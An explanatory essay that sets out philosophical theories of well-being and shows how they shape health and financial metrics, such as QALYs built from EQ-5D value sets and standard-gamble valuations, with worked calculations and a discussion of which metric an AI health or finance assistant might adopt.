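# Theories of Well-Being Built into Health and Financial Metrics

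## Theories of well-being and what a domain metric measures

Health services and financial agencies use domain metrics, which are numerical scores of how well people are doing in one area of life, such as health or money. The best known in health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines how long people live with how healthy they are. In personal finance, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes a Financial Well-Being Scale. Social surveys also measure life satisfaction, which is a person's rating of their life as a whole. All of these scores rest on assumptions about well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it. Those assumptions matter more when a developer uses such a score to decide what an AI assistant should recommend.

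A woman with chronic back pain asks a health assistant whether to have an operation that would probably end the pain but carries a small risk of death. Medical evidence can show how likely each outcome is, but the right advice also depends on how bad a year in pain is. The risk is hardly worth taking if such a year is nearly as good as a healthy one, but it may be worth taking if the year is far worse. The assistant could ask how she feels from hour to hour, what she would give up to be rid of the pain, or what the pain stops her from doing. Her answers may support different conclusions about how bad the pain is. She may have grown used to it and feel cheerful on most days, but still want very much to be free of it, and have lost her work as a carpenter because of it.

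### Theories of well-being

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful for getting something else. Health is plausibly one part of well-being in this sense. Wealth is the usual example of a merely instrumental good, and the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) uses it that way. A health score might therefore measure part of well-being, while a money score can at most measure something that tends to produce well-being, or how people feel about their money.

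Most philosophers follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting theories of well-being into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive classification, but Parfit's terms are the ones used in arguments about health metrics.

According to hedonism, well-being consists in pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience. Jeremy Bentham held that the value of an experience depends mainly on its intensity and duration. On this view the patient's year is as bad as it feels, and if she really has adapted, it is less bad than her friends suppose. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, without their knowing that the experiences weren't real. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want to write a novel,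 for example, and not just have the experience of writing one. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure from such activities when they value them for their own sake, so this reluctance is what we should expect if hedonism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unresolved and criticises dismissing hedonism on this one example. Douglas MacKay, a philosopher of public policy, makes a similar point to Nozick's in *Calculating QALYs*, observing that raising children or finishing a doctorate often brings a good deal of stress and little sensory pleasure, and that people can reasonably think these projects worth it.

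Preference-satisfaction theory holds that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Economists adopted it partly because choices are easier to observe than pleasure. But people want things that turn out badly for them. MacKay imagines someone from a small town who longs to live in New York because of Woody Allen's films, moves there, finds the noise and the cost unbearable, and goes home. The move satisfied the person's preference without making them better off. Preferences about health can go wrong in the same way, because many people have false beliefs about what it is like to live with a given condition.

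Defenders usually respond by restricting which preferences count. One restriction counts only the preferences a person would have if fully informed. This handles the New York case, but not John Rawls's example of a gifted mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her, and others think the case refutes the theory. Parfit's "global" version of the theory counts only desires about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. He imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, with free supplies for life. If every satisfied desire counted, becoming addicted would make a person better off, and the global version avoids that conclusion.

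Objective-list theory holds that some things, such as health, friendship or knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. On this view, losing her trade makes the carpenter's year in pain worse for her even if she is cheerful without it. Critics call this elitist, and Peter Railton wrote that a good which failed to engage the person at all would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the listed things benefit people only when they also want or enjoy them. Another is to put autonomy on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that accepting a theory of what is good for people doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on them. A developer could hold an objective-list theory and still build an assistant that leaves the decision about surgery entirely to the patient.

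Life-satisfaction theory holds that well-being consists in a person's judgement of how satisfied they are with their life overall, which survey researchers ask people to report on a scale from 0 to 10. Philosophers dispute whether it is a distinct fourth theory. Plant (2020), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that it is the same as the global preference theory, because people can judge their lives overall only by comparing them with how they want them to go. Dan Haybron had distinguished the two because preference satisfaction means getting what you want, whereas life satisfaction means thinking that you are getting it. Plant replies that either theory can be based on what people get or on what they think they are getting. Chris Heathwood defends a preference theory based on belief, and L. W. Sumner defends a life-satisfaction theory that discounts judgements based on false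 information.

Plant's reply is persuasive as philosophy, but Haybron's distinction still matters for measurement because a survey can only record what respondents believe. A woman who rates her life an 8 will still rate it an 8 after her adviser secretly empties her retirement account, even though her wish for a secure old age is already frustrated. Anyone who uses life satisfaction to score financial outcomes has to decide whether that 8 accurately measures her well-being.

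Plant also raises two objections to the theory itself. First, if a person's own judgement makes her life go well, she can have a perfect life by deciding that she has one, and governments could encourage people to give higher ratings instead of trying to make them richer. Second, the theory leaves out anyone who cannot judge a life as a whole, including dogs and some people with cognitive disabilities, whom a health metric needs to cover.

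### The three parts of a metric

The QALY puts health states on a scale where 0 is dead and 1 is full health. *Valuing Health* (Dolan and Metcalfe, 2012) explains that each value is then multiplied by how long the state lasts. Health services use QALYs to compare very different treatments, such as a hip replacement and a cancer drug.

Life-satisfaction scores come from a single question about life as a whole. Analysts who want a unit comparable to the QALY use the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

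Financial well-being scales measure how secure and free people feel about their money. The CFPB's *Measuring financial well-being* traces the agency's definition to a review of research and consultation with experts, among other work. The definition has four elements, which the law firm Ballard Spahr lists. People with financial well-being feel in control of their money from one day and month to the next, could cope with a sudden loss or expense, are on course to reach their goals, and can afford choices that let them enjoy life. In a toolkit for financial educators, the CFPB presents the score as a way to understand how a person feels about their finances. It calls financial well-being "a good reflection" of someone's financial situation, but not a direct measure of it.

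Each of these metrics has three parts. The description is what people are asked. The valuation is the rule that turns their answers into a number. The aggregation is how those numbers add up over time and across people.

| Metric | Description | Valuation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALY based on the EQ-5D questionnaire | Five questions about health | A table of values, usually built from stated preferences | Value multiplied by years, then summed over people |
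| WELLBY | One question about life as a whole | The respondent's own number from 0 to 10 | Points multiplied by years, then summed over people |
| CFPB Financial Well-Being Scale | Ten questions about money | A scoring table that gives a number from 0 to 100 | None built in, though users often compare group averages |

A theory of well-being can enter through any of the three. Whatever the description omits cannot change the score. The EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A strict hedonist would ask about walking only as a clue to how people feel, and an objective-list theorist might want a question about friendship. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has proposed a different description, which MacKay sets out in detail. It sorts health states into 24 combinations of six grades of activity limitation and four grades of suffering. The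 less severe limitations concern the range of work, recreation and social life generally available in a society, regardless of the patient's own plans. A carpenter and a novelist with the same bad back would therefore get the same description, even though the carpenter has lost far more of what she cared about.

Health economists have argued about theory most in their work on valuation. They distinguish decision utility, the value of an outcome as shown by people's choices or stated preferences, from experienced utility, its value as felt by the people experiencing it. Researchers measure decision utility with tasks such as the standard gamble, in which people say what risk of death they would accept to escape a health state, and the time trade-off, in which they say how many years of life they would give up to escape it. They measure experienced utility by asking people at random moments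 how they feel or by having them keep diaries. MacKay ties decision utility to preference-satisfaction theory and experienced utility to hedonism.

The same description of health can take either kind of valuation. Dolan (2011) used happiness data from a British household survey and new data from the United States to calculate new values for the existing health states in two questionnaires, the EQ-5D and the SF-6D. Dolan's "happiness" included ratings of life satisfaction as well as mood, so even that label does not necessarily indicate hedonism. An auditor therefore can't tell which theory a metric reflects just from knowing that it uses the EQ-5D.

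Aggregation gets less attention, but its assumptions are at least as strong. Multiplying a value by its duration and adding up the results assumes that the order of events does not matter, yet some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even when the totals are equal. Patients do not seem to add up moments either. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, describes a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman in which patients' later preferences had almost no correlation with the procedure's length (0.03) but a much stronger one (0.67) with an average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. A patient can therefore prefer a longer procedure that tapers off, even if its moments add up to a worse experience. Adding across people also assumes that one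 unit is worth the same whoever receives it. Summing QALYs therefore requires comparisons between people, although doubts about comparing one person's pleasure with another's helped push economists towards preferences.

### Defining well-being and giving evidence of it

People who use these metrics can treat a score as evidence of well-being, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of fever without being what fever consists in. This is a weaker claim than the one considered so far, that the metrics define well-being.

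Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend economists' use of preferences in this way. They reject preference-satisfaction theory because people can want what is bad for them, but argue that preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Hausman's later version, as Hersch sets it out, requires that the person have true beliefs about the options, be competent to evaluate them, and be choosing for the sake of her own well-being. The woman with back pain may fail to meet these conditions because she misunderstands what recovery involves, is too exhausted to weigh it, or wants the operation mainly so that her husband can stop looking after her. In the last case, her choice could be sensible and still be poor evidence of what is good for her.

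Checking the conditions seems to require some idea of what is good for people. Hausman relies on platitudes that people can accept without settling on a theory, such as that enjoyment adds to well-being and illness reduces it. Hersch objects that platitudes support life-satisfaction surveys and measures of momentary feeling equally well, so they do not help when the measures disagree. Policy-makers must then commit to a theory, choose a measure for convenience, or stop trying to promote well-being.

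How much this objection matters depends on how often the measures disagree. The Happier Lives Institute notes that the theories often converge, since someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on all of them. Money is one of the exceptions it gives, because a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises day-to-day happiness. Health can also be a weak indicator of well-being. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a study of people towards the end of life in which illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported well-being. Hersch's objection therefore matters in both health and finance, the areas where assistants are most likely to borrow a metric.

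Some defenses of health metrics do not treat them as measures of individual well-being. MacKay suggests reading preference-based values as the result of a fair procedure, something like a vote, in which hedonists can judge health states by how they feel and keen footballers can put a low value on life without a foot. Hausman would have public bodies set aside the private value of health, which depends on a person's own goals. In *Valuing health*, he argues that they should allocate resources according to the public value of health, which concerns the whole range of activities open to people. Both arguments concern how a state should divide a budget among citizens who disagree. Neither gives the woman with back pain a reason to accept the resulting number as a measure of how good her own year is, so a developer who uses a public metric in private advice needs a separate justification.

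### The attraction for an assistant

Developers have good reasons to want a ready-made target for well-being. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on users' immediate approval rewards assistants for pleasing people, and they ask providers to offer a mode optimised for long-term well-being. They do not commit to a single philosophical theory, and they suggest measuring well-being partly with established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes success criteria for AI that draw on a six-domain framework, with one domain for physical and mental health and another for financial security. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests models in simulated conversations and also groups its metrics by area of life, though its metric on financial decisions falls under both "career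 and finance" and "cognition and judgment".

A domain metric looks convenient because a health or money assistant has a defined job, and public bodies already use or publish a score for each domain. Developers seem able to take their target from the assistant's role without saying whether a good life consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences or a list of goods. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) warns that training a system towards a single proxy for well-being may distort the flourishing it is supposed to serve. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* asks developers to be open about the assumptions behind whatever measure they use. For developers who adopt an existing quality-adjusted life year (QALY) measure, that would mean disclosing which questions describe a health state, whose preferences or feelings set its value, and why a year at that value should count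 the same for every user.

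## How questionnaire answers become quality-adjusted life years

A QALY calculation starts with the five answers on the EQ-5D. In the three-level version, each question has three possible answers: no problems (level 1), some or moderate problems (level 2), and extreme problems or inability (level 3). The levels form a five-digit code in the order mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. For example, a patient in state 11223 has no trouble walking or washing, some problems with usual activities, moderate pain and extreme anxiety. There are 243 possible states, including 11111, which means no problems on any question.

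A value set turns the code into a number. The example here uses the UK value set from the 1990s. *Better data for better decisions* (Cooper) reports that NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, was still using this set in 2026 while planning to move to a new one for the five-level version. The older set comes from a 1993 survey, which *Issues in the Valuation of Health Outcomes* (Dolan, 1997) describes in detail. Interviewers asked 3,395 people time trade-off questions about health states lasting ten years. Nobody could value all 243 states, so each person valued 13 from a pool of 43, and the researchers estimated the rest with a statistical model.

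### The deductions

The model starts from 1 and deducts for any departure from full health, for the severity of each problem, and for having any problem at the most severe level (Dolan, Gudex and colleagues, 1995, *A social tariff for EuroQol*). The table applies these deductions to the anxious patient before and after a treatment that removes only his anxiety.

| Reason for deduction | Before (11223) | After (11221) |
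|---|---|---|
| Any problem at all | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Some problems with usual activities | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Moderate pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Extreme anxiety or depression | 0.236 | 0 |
| Any extreme problem | 0.269 | 0 |
| **Value (1 minus the deductions)** | **0.255** | **0.760** |

The 0.081 applies once, however many problems a person has. It leaves a gap between 1 and the next-highest value, 0.883, which is for a person who has some problems with usual activities and no other problems. The deductions for particular problems do not depend on each other, so moderate pain lowers the value by 0.123 whether or not the person is also anxious.

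The 0.269 deduction also applies only once. Dolan found that respondents would give up much more life to avoid extreme problems than to avoid several moderate ones. The median value for moderate problems on all five questions (22222) was 0.13 higher than for extreme anxiety or depression alone (11113). The extra deduction helps the model fit this pattern, but it also means that the same relief can raise two patients' values by very different amounts. Removing the anxiety gains this patient 0.505, more than half of which comes from no longer incurring the extra deduction. A patient who also has extreme pain (11233) would gain only 0.236 from the same relief, because the deduction would still apply.

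Severe states can have values below zero. The worst, 33333, has a value of −0.594, so keeping someone alive in it for another year reduces the QALY total.

Devlin, Abangma and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting uncertainty as standard errors around point estimates of values*, re-estimated the model and calculated a standard error of about 0.01 for each state's value. This measures only the uncertainty in an average, assuming that the model has the right form. Individual answers varied far more, and Dolan suggested that respondents may have found it hard to imagine being in the states. We can therefore infer little from a value of 0.255 about how bad state 11223 would be for any particular person.

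### Years and discounting

Analysts then multiply the value of a health state by the years spent in it. Tsuchiya and Dolan (2005), in *The QALY model and individual preferences for health states and health profiles*, write the simplest formula for the gain from treatment as T₁Q₁ − T₀Q₀, where T is years of survival, Q is the value of the health state, and the subscripts stand for with treatment (1) and without it (0). If the patient lives four years either way, the gain is 4 × 0.760 − 4 × 0.255, or 2.02 QALYs. If the treatment also gave him a fifth year in the better state, the gain would rise by 0.760. When outcomes are uncertain, analysts multiply the QALYs from each outcome by its probability and add the results.

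Many analysts also discount later years, giving them less weight than earlier ones. At an illustrative discount rate of 3% a year, with the first year counted in full, the yearly gains are 0.505, 0.490, 0.476 and 0.462. The total falls from 2.02 to about 1.93 QALYs.

### What the description leaves out

The EQ-5D's question on usual activities mentions family and leisure, so the answer can reflect an illness that stops someone from seeing friends. But the questionnaire misses loneliness in a person who can still do everything he used to do, unless he reports it as anxiety or depression. Bad sleep counts only if it affects one of the five answers. A retired woman who sees no purpose in her days but has no trouble getting through them can truthfully report no problems. No question covers dignity, so two patients who cannot wash themselves get the same deduction for self-care, even if one has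 a considerate nurse and the other's carers leave her undressed in a corridor.

The original version of the EQ-5D had a separate question on social relationships, according to Shah, Mulhern and colleagues in *Views of the UK general public on important aspects of health*. The designers also considered a question on energy, but left it out because it made no significant difference to how people rated their own health or valued health states. They meant the EQ-5D to cover a "common core" of health and to be used alongside more detailed questionnaires, but researchers increasingly use it alone.

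Shah and colleagues asked 436 members of the UK public whether the five questions missed any important aspect of health, and 179 named something. The senses, especially sight and hearing, came up 50 times, relationships 15 times, and tiredness or sleep 4 times. Half of the sample reported no problems on any of the five questions, yet most of these people rated their health below 100 on a 0 to 100 scale. The survey may understate the omissions, because respondents had just valued EQ-5D states in an interview and many were in good health. Patients and other health service users in *Healthcare consumer acceptability of routine use of the EQ-5D-5L in clinical care* thought the questionnaire covered most of what mattered to them, but said it lacked questions on sleep, fatigue, balance and cognition. In Kenya, most participants in *Experiences administering the EuroQol five-dimension five-level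 (EQ-5D-5L)* described health in terms close to the five questions. The EQ-5D therefore seems to be a reasonable short description of health, but a poor description of how well someone's life is going.

The fixed list makes the EQ-5D resemble an objective-list theory. Respondents' preferences determine how much each item counts, but not which items are included. Someone who would give up ten years of life to mend a friendship cannot add friendship to the list, and a writer who doesn't mind having some trouble walking still loses 0.069 from their score for it. The think tank Rethink Priorities similarly links the ICECAP questionnaires, which measure what people are able to do and be, to an "objective list" notion of well-being.

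The metric only partly resembles an objective-list theory. If the public had been unwilling to give up any time alive to avoid a health problem, that problem would have had zero weight, but an objective-list theorist could say the public was wrong. The metric also differs from hybrid theories that require each person to want or enjoy the listed goods, because a value set averages other people's preferences.

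### When QALYs represent one person's preferences

Even if the five questions covered everything a patient cared about, multiplying value by years could misrepresent her preferences. Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein studied this problem because of treatment choices in heart and kidney disease, and in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* (1980) they worked out conditions under which the multiplication is correct. They assumed that people follow expected utility theory, ranking risky options by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. Each condition rules out some preferences that seem reasonable.

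**The value of a state must not depend on how long it lasts.** A patient might put up with constant nausea for three months but prefer death to thirty years of it. The state would then have a positive value for her over three months and a negative value over thirty years, so no single number could represent it. Tsuchiya and Dolan's review includes a study of 20 health professionals in which up to 75%, depending on the state, had a limit on how long they would put up with it. The four-year example above also relies on this condition, because the survey respondents imagined ten years in each state.

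**When health changes over time, the value of a state must not depend on what comes before or after it.** Someone who would rather have a bad year first to get it over with violates this condition, unless discounting explains the preference. In one study in the review, 63 women valued a worsening course of breast cancer both as a whole and in separate stages. Their values for the stages added up to 30–50% more QALYs than their value for the whole course. The researchers suggested that knowing death was coming made the earlier years worse.

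**The share of life a person would trade for better health must stay the same however long she has left.** Someone who would give up two of her last ten years to be free of pain must also be willing to give up about ten weeks if she has one year left. A mother who wants to live to see her daughter's graduation next summer might accept the first trade and refuse the second. In another study, about a quarter of 64 hospital inpatients would give up some time when they had longer to live, but none when they had less than a year.

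**The person must be neutral towards risk over years of life.** She must be indifferent between ten years for certain and an even chance of twenty years or none. Suppose the woman with chronic back pain is in state 11221 and agrees that it is worth 0.760. An operation would either restore her to full health or kill her, and would not otherwise change how long she lives. It gives her more expected QALYs than going without if the risk of death is below 24%. With twenty years ahead of her and a 20% risk, she can expect 16 QALYs with the operation and 15.2 without it. She could still reasonably refuse it because she has young children and cares most about being alive for the next few years.

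Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, show that risk neutrality does most of the work. If a person is risk-neutral in every health state, the utility of living in a given state rises in a straight line with the number of years. They add what they call the zero-condition, which says that living for zero years is equally good in every health state. All the lines must then start from the same point, which can be set at 0. What remains is the QALY formula for a constant state of health:

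U(Q, T) = V(Q) × T

Here U is the utility of living T years in health state Q, and V(Q) is the value of that state. Anyone who accepts the zero-condition and risk neutrality in every state must also accept the conditions on duration and on the constant share of life. The patient with nausea and the mother waiting for the graduation therefore also depart from risk neutrality. The condition on what comes before or after a state is a separate assumption, because the proof covers only constant health.

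Bleichrodt and colleagues say that studies generally find the assumption of risk neutrality to be false, so QALYs can at best be an approximation. Discounting later years helps somewhat, because someone who is risk neutral over discounted years is risk averse over actual years. Mehrez and Gafni (1989), in *Quality-adjusted Life Years, Utility Theory, and Healthy-years Equivalents*, proposed the larger change of asking people to value whole courses of health directly. This avoids assuming that the value of a course is the sum of the values of its parts, but there are far too many possible courses to build a value set for them.

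Tsuchiya and Dolan found that the conditions on duration and sequence fit average answers much better than individual ones. People often violated the conditions in different directions, and some of the differences may be noise. Some tests may also have been too easy to pass, because people asked about ten years and then twenty may simply double their first answer. A good fit on average helps a health service choose treatments for a large population, but it is much less helpful to an adviser whose patient is one of the exceptions.

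### Adding QALYs across people

If every patient met all these conditions, each patient's QALYs would rank that patient's own options correctly, but they would not show how to compare one patient's gain with another's. Expected utility theory doesn't fix the size of the units, so multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten would change none of her choices but would make her count for ten times as much in a total. Setting a year in full health at 1 for everybody removes the problem by convention. Torrance and Feeny (1989), in *Utilities and Quality-Adjusted Life Years*, describe utilities as a tool for individual decisions and say that combining them across a group requires further assumptions.

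The usual assumption is that "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY", whoever gains it. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, list this among the value judgements behind QALYs, separately from the conditions on individual preferences. Under this assumption, with the UK value set, relieving 17 people of moderate pain for one year, while they still have some problems with their usual activities, counts for slightly more (17 × 0.123, or 2.09 QALYs) than freeing one person of extreme anxiety for four years (2.02 QALYs). Adding a year to the life of someone who stays in state 11223 gains only 0.255 QALYs, about a quarter of what the same year gains for someone in full health.

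None of the 18 people in that comparison has a preference about their own health that settles who should come first. They may have views about what is fair, but those concern how to treat other people, and the survey did not ask for them. Turner and colleagues note that economists usually justify QALYs by treating health itself, rather than satisfying preferences, as the goal of health care. On that view, the total measures an amount of health, which makes the addition easier to understand, but someone still has to decide that only the total matters and not who receives the health.

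Many members of the public seem to disagree with that decision. *QALY maximisation and people's preferences* (2005), a review by Dolan, Shaw, Tsuchiya and Williams, found that people give less weight to each further improvement in quality or length of life and care about who benefits. Some health economists therefore use severity modifiers, which give extra weight to gains for people with severe illness. A weight of 1.1 on the anxious patient's gain would raise it to 2.22 and put him ahead of the 17 people in moderate pain.

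## Valuing a health state by standard gamble

The UK values used for the anxious patient came from the time trade-off, but other metrics rely on the standard gamble, which uses risks of death instead of years of life. One is the Health Utilities Index Mark 3, whose eight headings include vision, hearing and cognition. Schönhuber (2020), in *A Defence of Health-Related Quality of Life Measurement Against Hausman's (2015) Critique*, notes that the index's values usually come from the standard gamble together with some other tools.

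### The procedure

The respondent reads a description of a health state and imagines living in it for a fixed time, often ten years, and then dying. The interviewer offers a treatment that would either give her full health for the same ten years, with probability p, or kill her almost immediately, with probability 1 − p. The interviewer varies p until she finds the two options equally good, and that p is the value of the state. If the woman with chronic back pain would accept a 5% risk of death to be rid of the pain, would refuse a 15% risk, and cannot decide at 10%, her state has a value of 0.90.

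Interviewers can lower the chance of full health step by step, or jump between high and low chances, which *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* calls the ping-pong method. Online surveys can show all the choices at once. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) gave 302 members of the UK public a list of gambles for each state, with the risk of death falling from 100% to 0% in steps of ten percentage points. The states described life with seizures caused by a brain tumour, including effects such as worry and social isolation. Life with one seizure a year, without loss of awareness, had an average value of 0.504, which means respondents would on average accept about an even chance of dying within a week to escape it.

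That is a surprisingly high risk, and the list format may explain some of it. Robinson and colleagues warn that a list can draw people towards its middle, and this average fell almost exactly there. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.361. Although 65% of respondents said they fully understood the task, 56% found it at least a little difficult.

The same survey used a "chained" gamble for single seizures, because it makes little sense to ask people to risk death to avoid one bad day. Respondents first valued a severe state in the usual way. They then chose between a day with a seizure and a gamble that would give them either a day in full health or a day in the severe state. Someone who values the severe state at 0.30 and is indifferent when the chance of full health is 0.50 gives the seizure day a value of 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30, or 0.65.

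Some respondents would rather die at once than live in the state described. For them, the analyst makes death the certain option. The treatment now gives full health with probability p and leaves the person in the bad state with probability 1 − p. Indifference at p = 0.20 implies a value of −0.25, and indifference at p = 0.90 implies −9. Values can't exceed 1 but have no lower limit, so a few respondents can greatly lower an average unless the analyst caps or rescales their answers.

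### Deriving the value

These calculations assume expected utility theory, so indifference means that the certain state has the same utility as the probability-weighted average of the gamble's outcomes. With full health at 1 and death at 0:

u(state) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

For a state worse than dead, the certain option has a utility of 0, so 0 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × u(state), which gives u(state) = −p/(1 − p). The method works for any three outcomes a person can rank. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* (2026) uses it to value levels of life satisfaction instead of health.

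Both sides of the usual gamble involve the same number of years, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that twenty years are worth twice as much as ten. But the QALY formula still requires p to stay the same however long the state lasts. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues tested this on economics students in Spain in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (2005). One state combined moderate pain and anxiety with some problems in walking and self-care. Its median value was 0.58 when it lasted 13 years, 0.68 for 24 years and 0.72 for 38 years. The typical student would therefore accept up to a 42% risk of death to avoid 13 years in that state, but only up to a 28% risk to avoid 38 years.

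### From choices to well-being

Expected utility theory rests on axioms that economists trace to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness requires that, given any two options, a person either prefer one or find them equally good. Transitivity requires her to prefer full health to death if she prefers full health to back pain and back pain to death. Continuity requires that some gamble between full health and death be exactly as good for her as the back pain. Independence requires that her preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. If she prefers surgery to injections, she must also prefer a coin toss between surgery and no treatment to a coin toss between injections and no treatment. *Nash Was a First to Axiomatize Expected Utility* (2016) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state independence, and credits John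 Nash and Jacob Marschak with doing so first.

Anyone who satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory chooses as if she had given each outcome a number and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average. A person who would accept no risk of death, however small, to cure a mild rash violates the continuity axiom. The standard gamble gives her rash a value of 1, the same as full health, even though she would prefer not to have it.

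These values represent choices under risk. Suppose the carpenter has a sister whose back pain is just as severe and limiting, but who hates to gamble with her life and would accept only a 2% risk. Her state has a value of 0.98, and the carpenter's has a value of 0.90. To conclude that the pain reduces the carpenter's well-being five times as much as the sister's, an analyst must also assume that differences in utility match differences in how well life goes. Preference-satisfaction theory does not justify this assumption by itself, because it implies only that each person is better off with the option they prefer, not that the risk they accept measures how much better off they are.

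Treating the answers only as evidence of well-being requires assuming less, but Hausman doubts that people can judge such choices well, because hardly anyone thinks about them. Schönhuber replies that even biased judgements can indicate something about well-being. Others defend asking members of the public as a way of respecting them as persons. Jay Zameska (2019), in *Valuing Health: Against the Ethical View*, objects that respect requires deferring only to autonomous preferences, and argues that preferences about health states are not autonomous. Even if respect did justify consulting people, that would not show that their answers measure well-being.

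### Attitudes to risk

The sisters' answers differ because a standard gamble combines how bad a state is with how willing someone is to take risks. Some economists, including Bleichrodt and colleagues, find it appealing that such methods bring people's attitudes to risk into the analysis of decisions. *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of patients' preferences between two cancer operations, describes the gamble as the gold standard partly because it involves risk. Treatments often have uncertain results, and a patient who dreads a small chance of death has a good reason to weigh it heavily.

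The standard gamble works well for the carpenter's operation, which is itself a gamble between a cure and death. If the surgeon puts the risk of death at 5%, her answer implies that she would have the operation. The method works less well when she compares two painkillers, neither of which could kill her. Her sister's fear of dying is irrelevant to that kind of choice, yet it cuts the measured benefit of a year without pain from 0.10 to 0.02 QALYs. A health service that used the lower figure would undervalue pain relief for the sister because of a risk the treatment doesn't carry.

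### Probability weighting and loss aversion

Even a person's attitude to risk may not come through accurately. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose, holds that they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed this function for the weight given to a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

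When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61. For the carpenter's stated 0.90, the numerator is 0.90^0.61, or 0.938. The sum in the brackets is 0.938 + 0.245, and raising it to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.318. Dividing 0.938 by 1.318 gives a weight of 0.71. She knows the chance of a cure is 90%, but it affects her choice as a 71% chance would affect someone who followed expected utility theory. The corrected value of her state is therefore about 0.71, and the gain from a year without pain rises from 0.10 to 0.29 QALYs.

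That calculation treats both living in pain and full health as gains compared with death. A respondent may instead start from the life she is certain to have and see death as a loss. Prospect theory also says that people are loss averse, meaning that losses weigh more with them than gains of the same size. If u is the value of the state, a cure would gain her 1 − u and death would cost her u. She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

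w⁺(p) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights for gains and losses, and λ is the extra importance of losses. Solving for u gives w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 2.25 for λ and 0.69 for the losses γ. The table applies their estimates to four possible answers.

| Stated value | Corrected for weighting, with no losses | Corrected for weighting and loss aversion |
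|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

### Correcting the answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed correcting gamble answers for both effects before using them to recommend decisions. They preferred to resolve inconsistencies with the respondent in person and offered correction formulas for cases where that is impossible. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the standard gamble and a variant in which people state a number of years instead of a probability.

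Later results were mixed. In the Spanish experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared five ways of asking about risk, and many discrepancies remained when they used Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. Parameters fitted to the students' own answers worked better but didn't remove every difference. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) measured weighting and loss aversion separately for each of 97 students in Rotterdam. Their corrections lowered the average value of one fairly mild state from 0.75 to 0.506 and brought the gamble into line with the time trade-off. But the students' weighting was much weaker than the 1992 estimates suggest. The median γ was 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses, and the median λ was 2. With those medians, the full correction would lower the carpenter's 0.90 to about 0.77 instead of 0.65. For gains, 42% of the students showed the opposite pattern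 of weighting, so a standard correction could move an individual patient's answer in the wrong direction.

Economists also disagree about loss aversion itself. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* (Harrison and Swarthout, 2016) found that most of its participants, who played for real money, ignored the framing of a loss and considered only the net payment. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2023) defends loss aversion with a newer test. The formula for health also depends on which outcome respondents use as their starting point, and Lipman and colleagues cite evidence that some people use full health.

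Better estimates would not settle whether to make the correction. The carpenter said she would refuse an operation with more than a 10% risk of death. An adviser who corrects her answer to 0.65 and then maximises expected utility will recommend surgery at any risk below 35%, including a 20% risk, which she said she would refuse. That adviser must believe that her real preference differs from the one she expressed. If the adviser doesn't correct her answer, any distortion in it carries over into decisions about painkillers and makes her pain look less serious than she may think it is.

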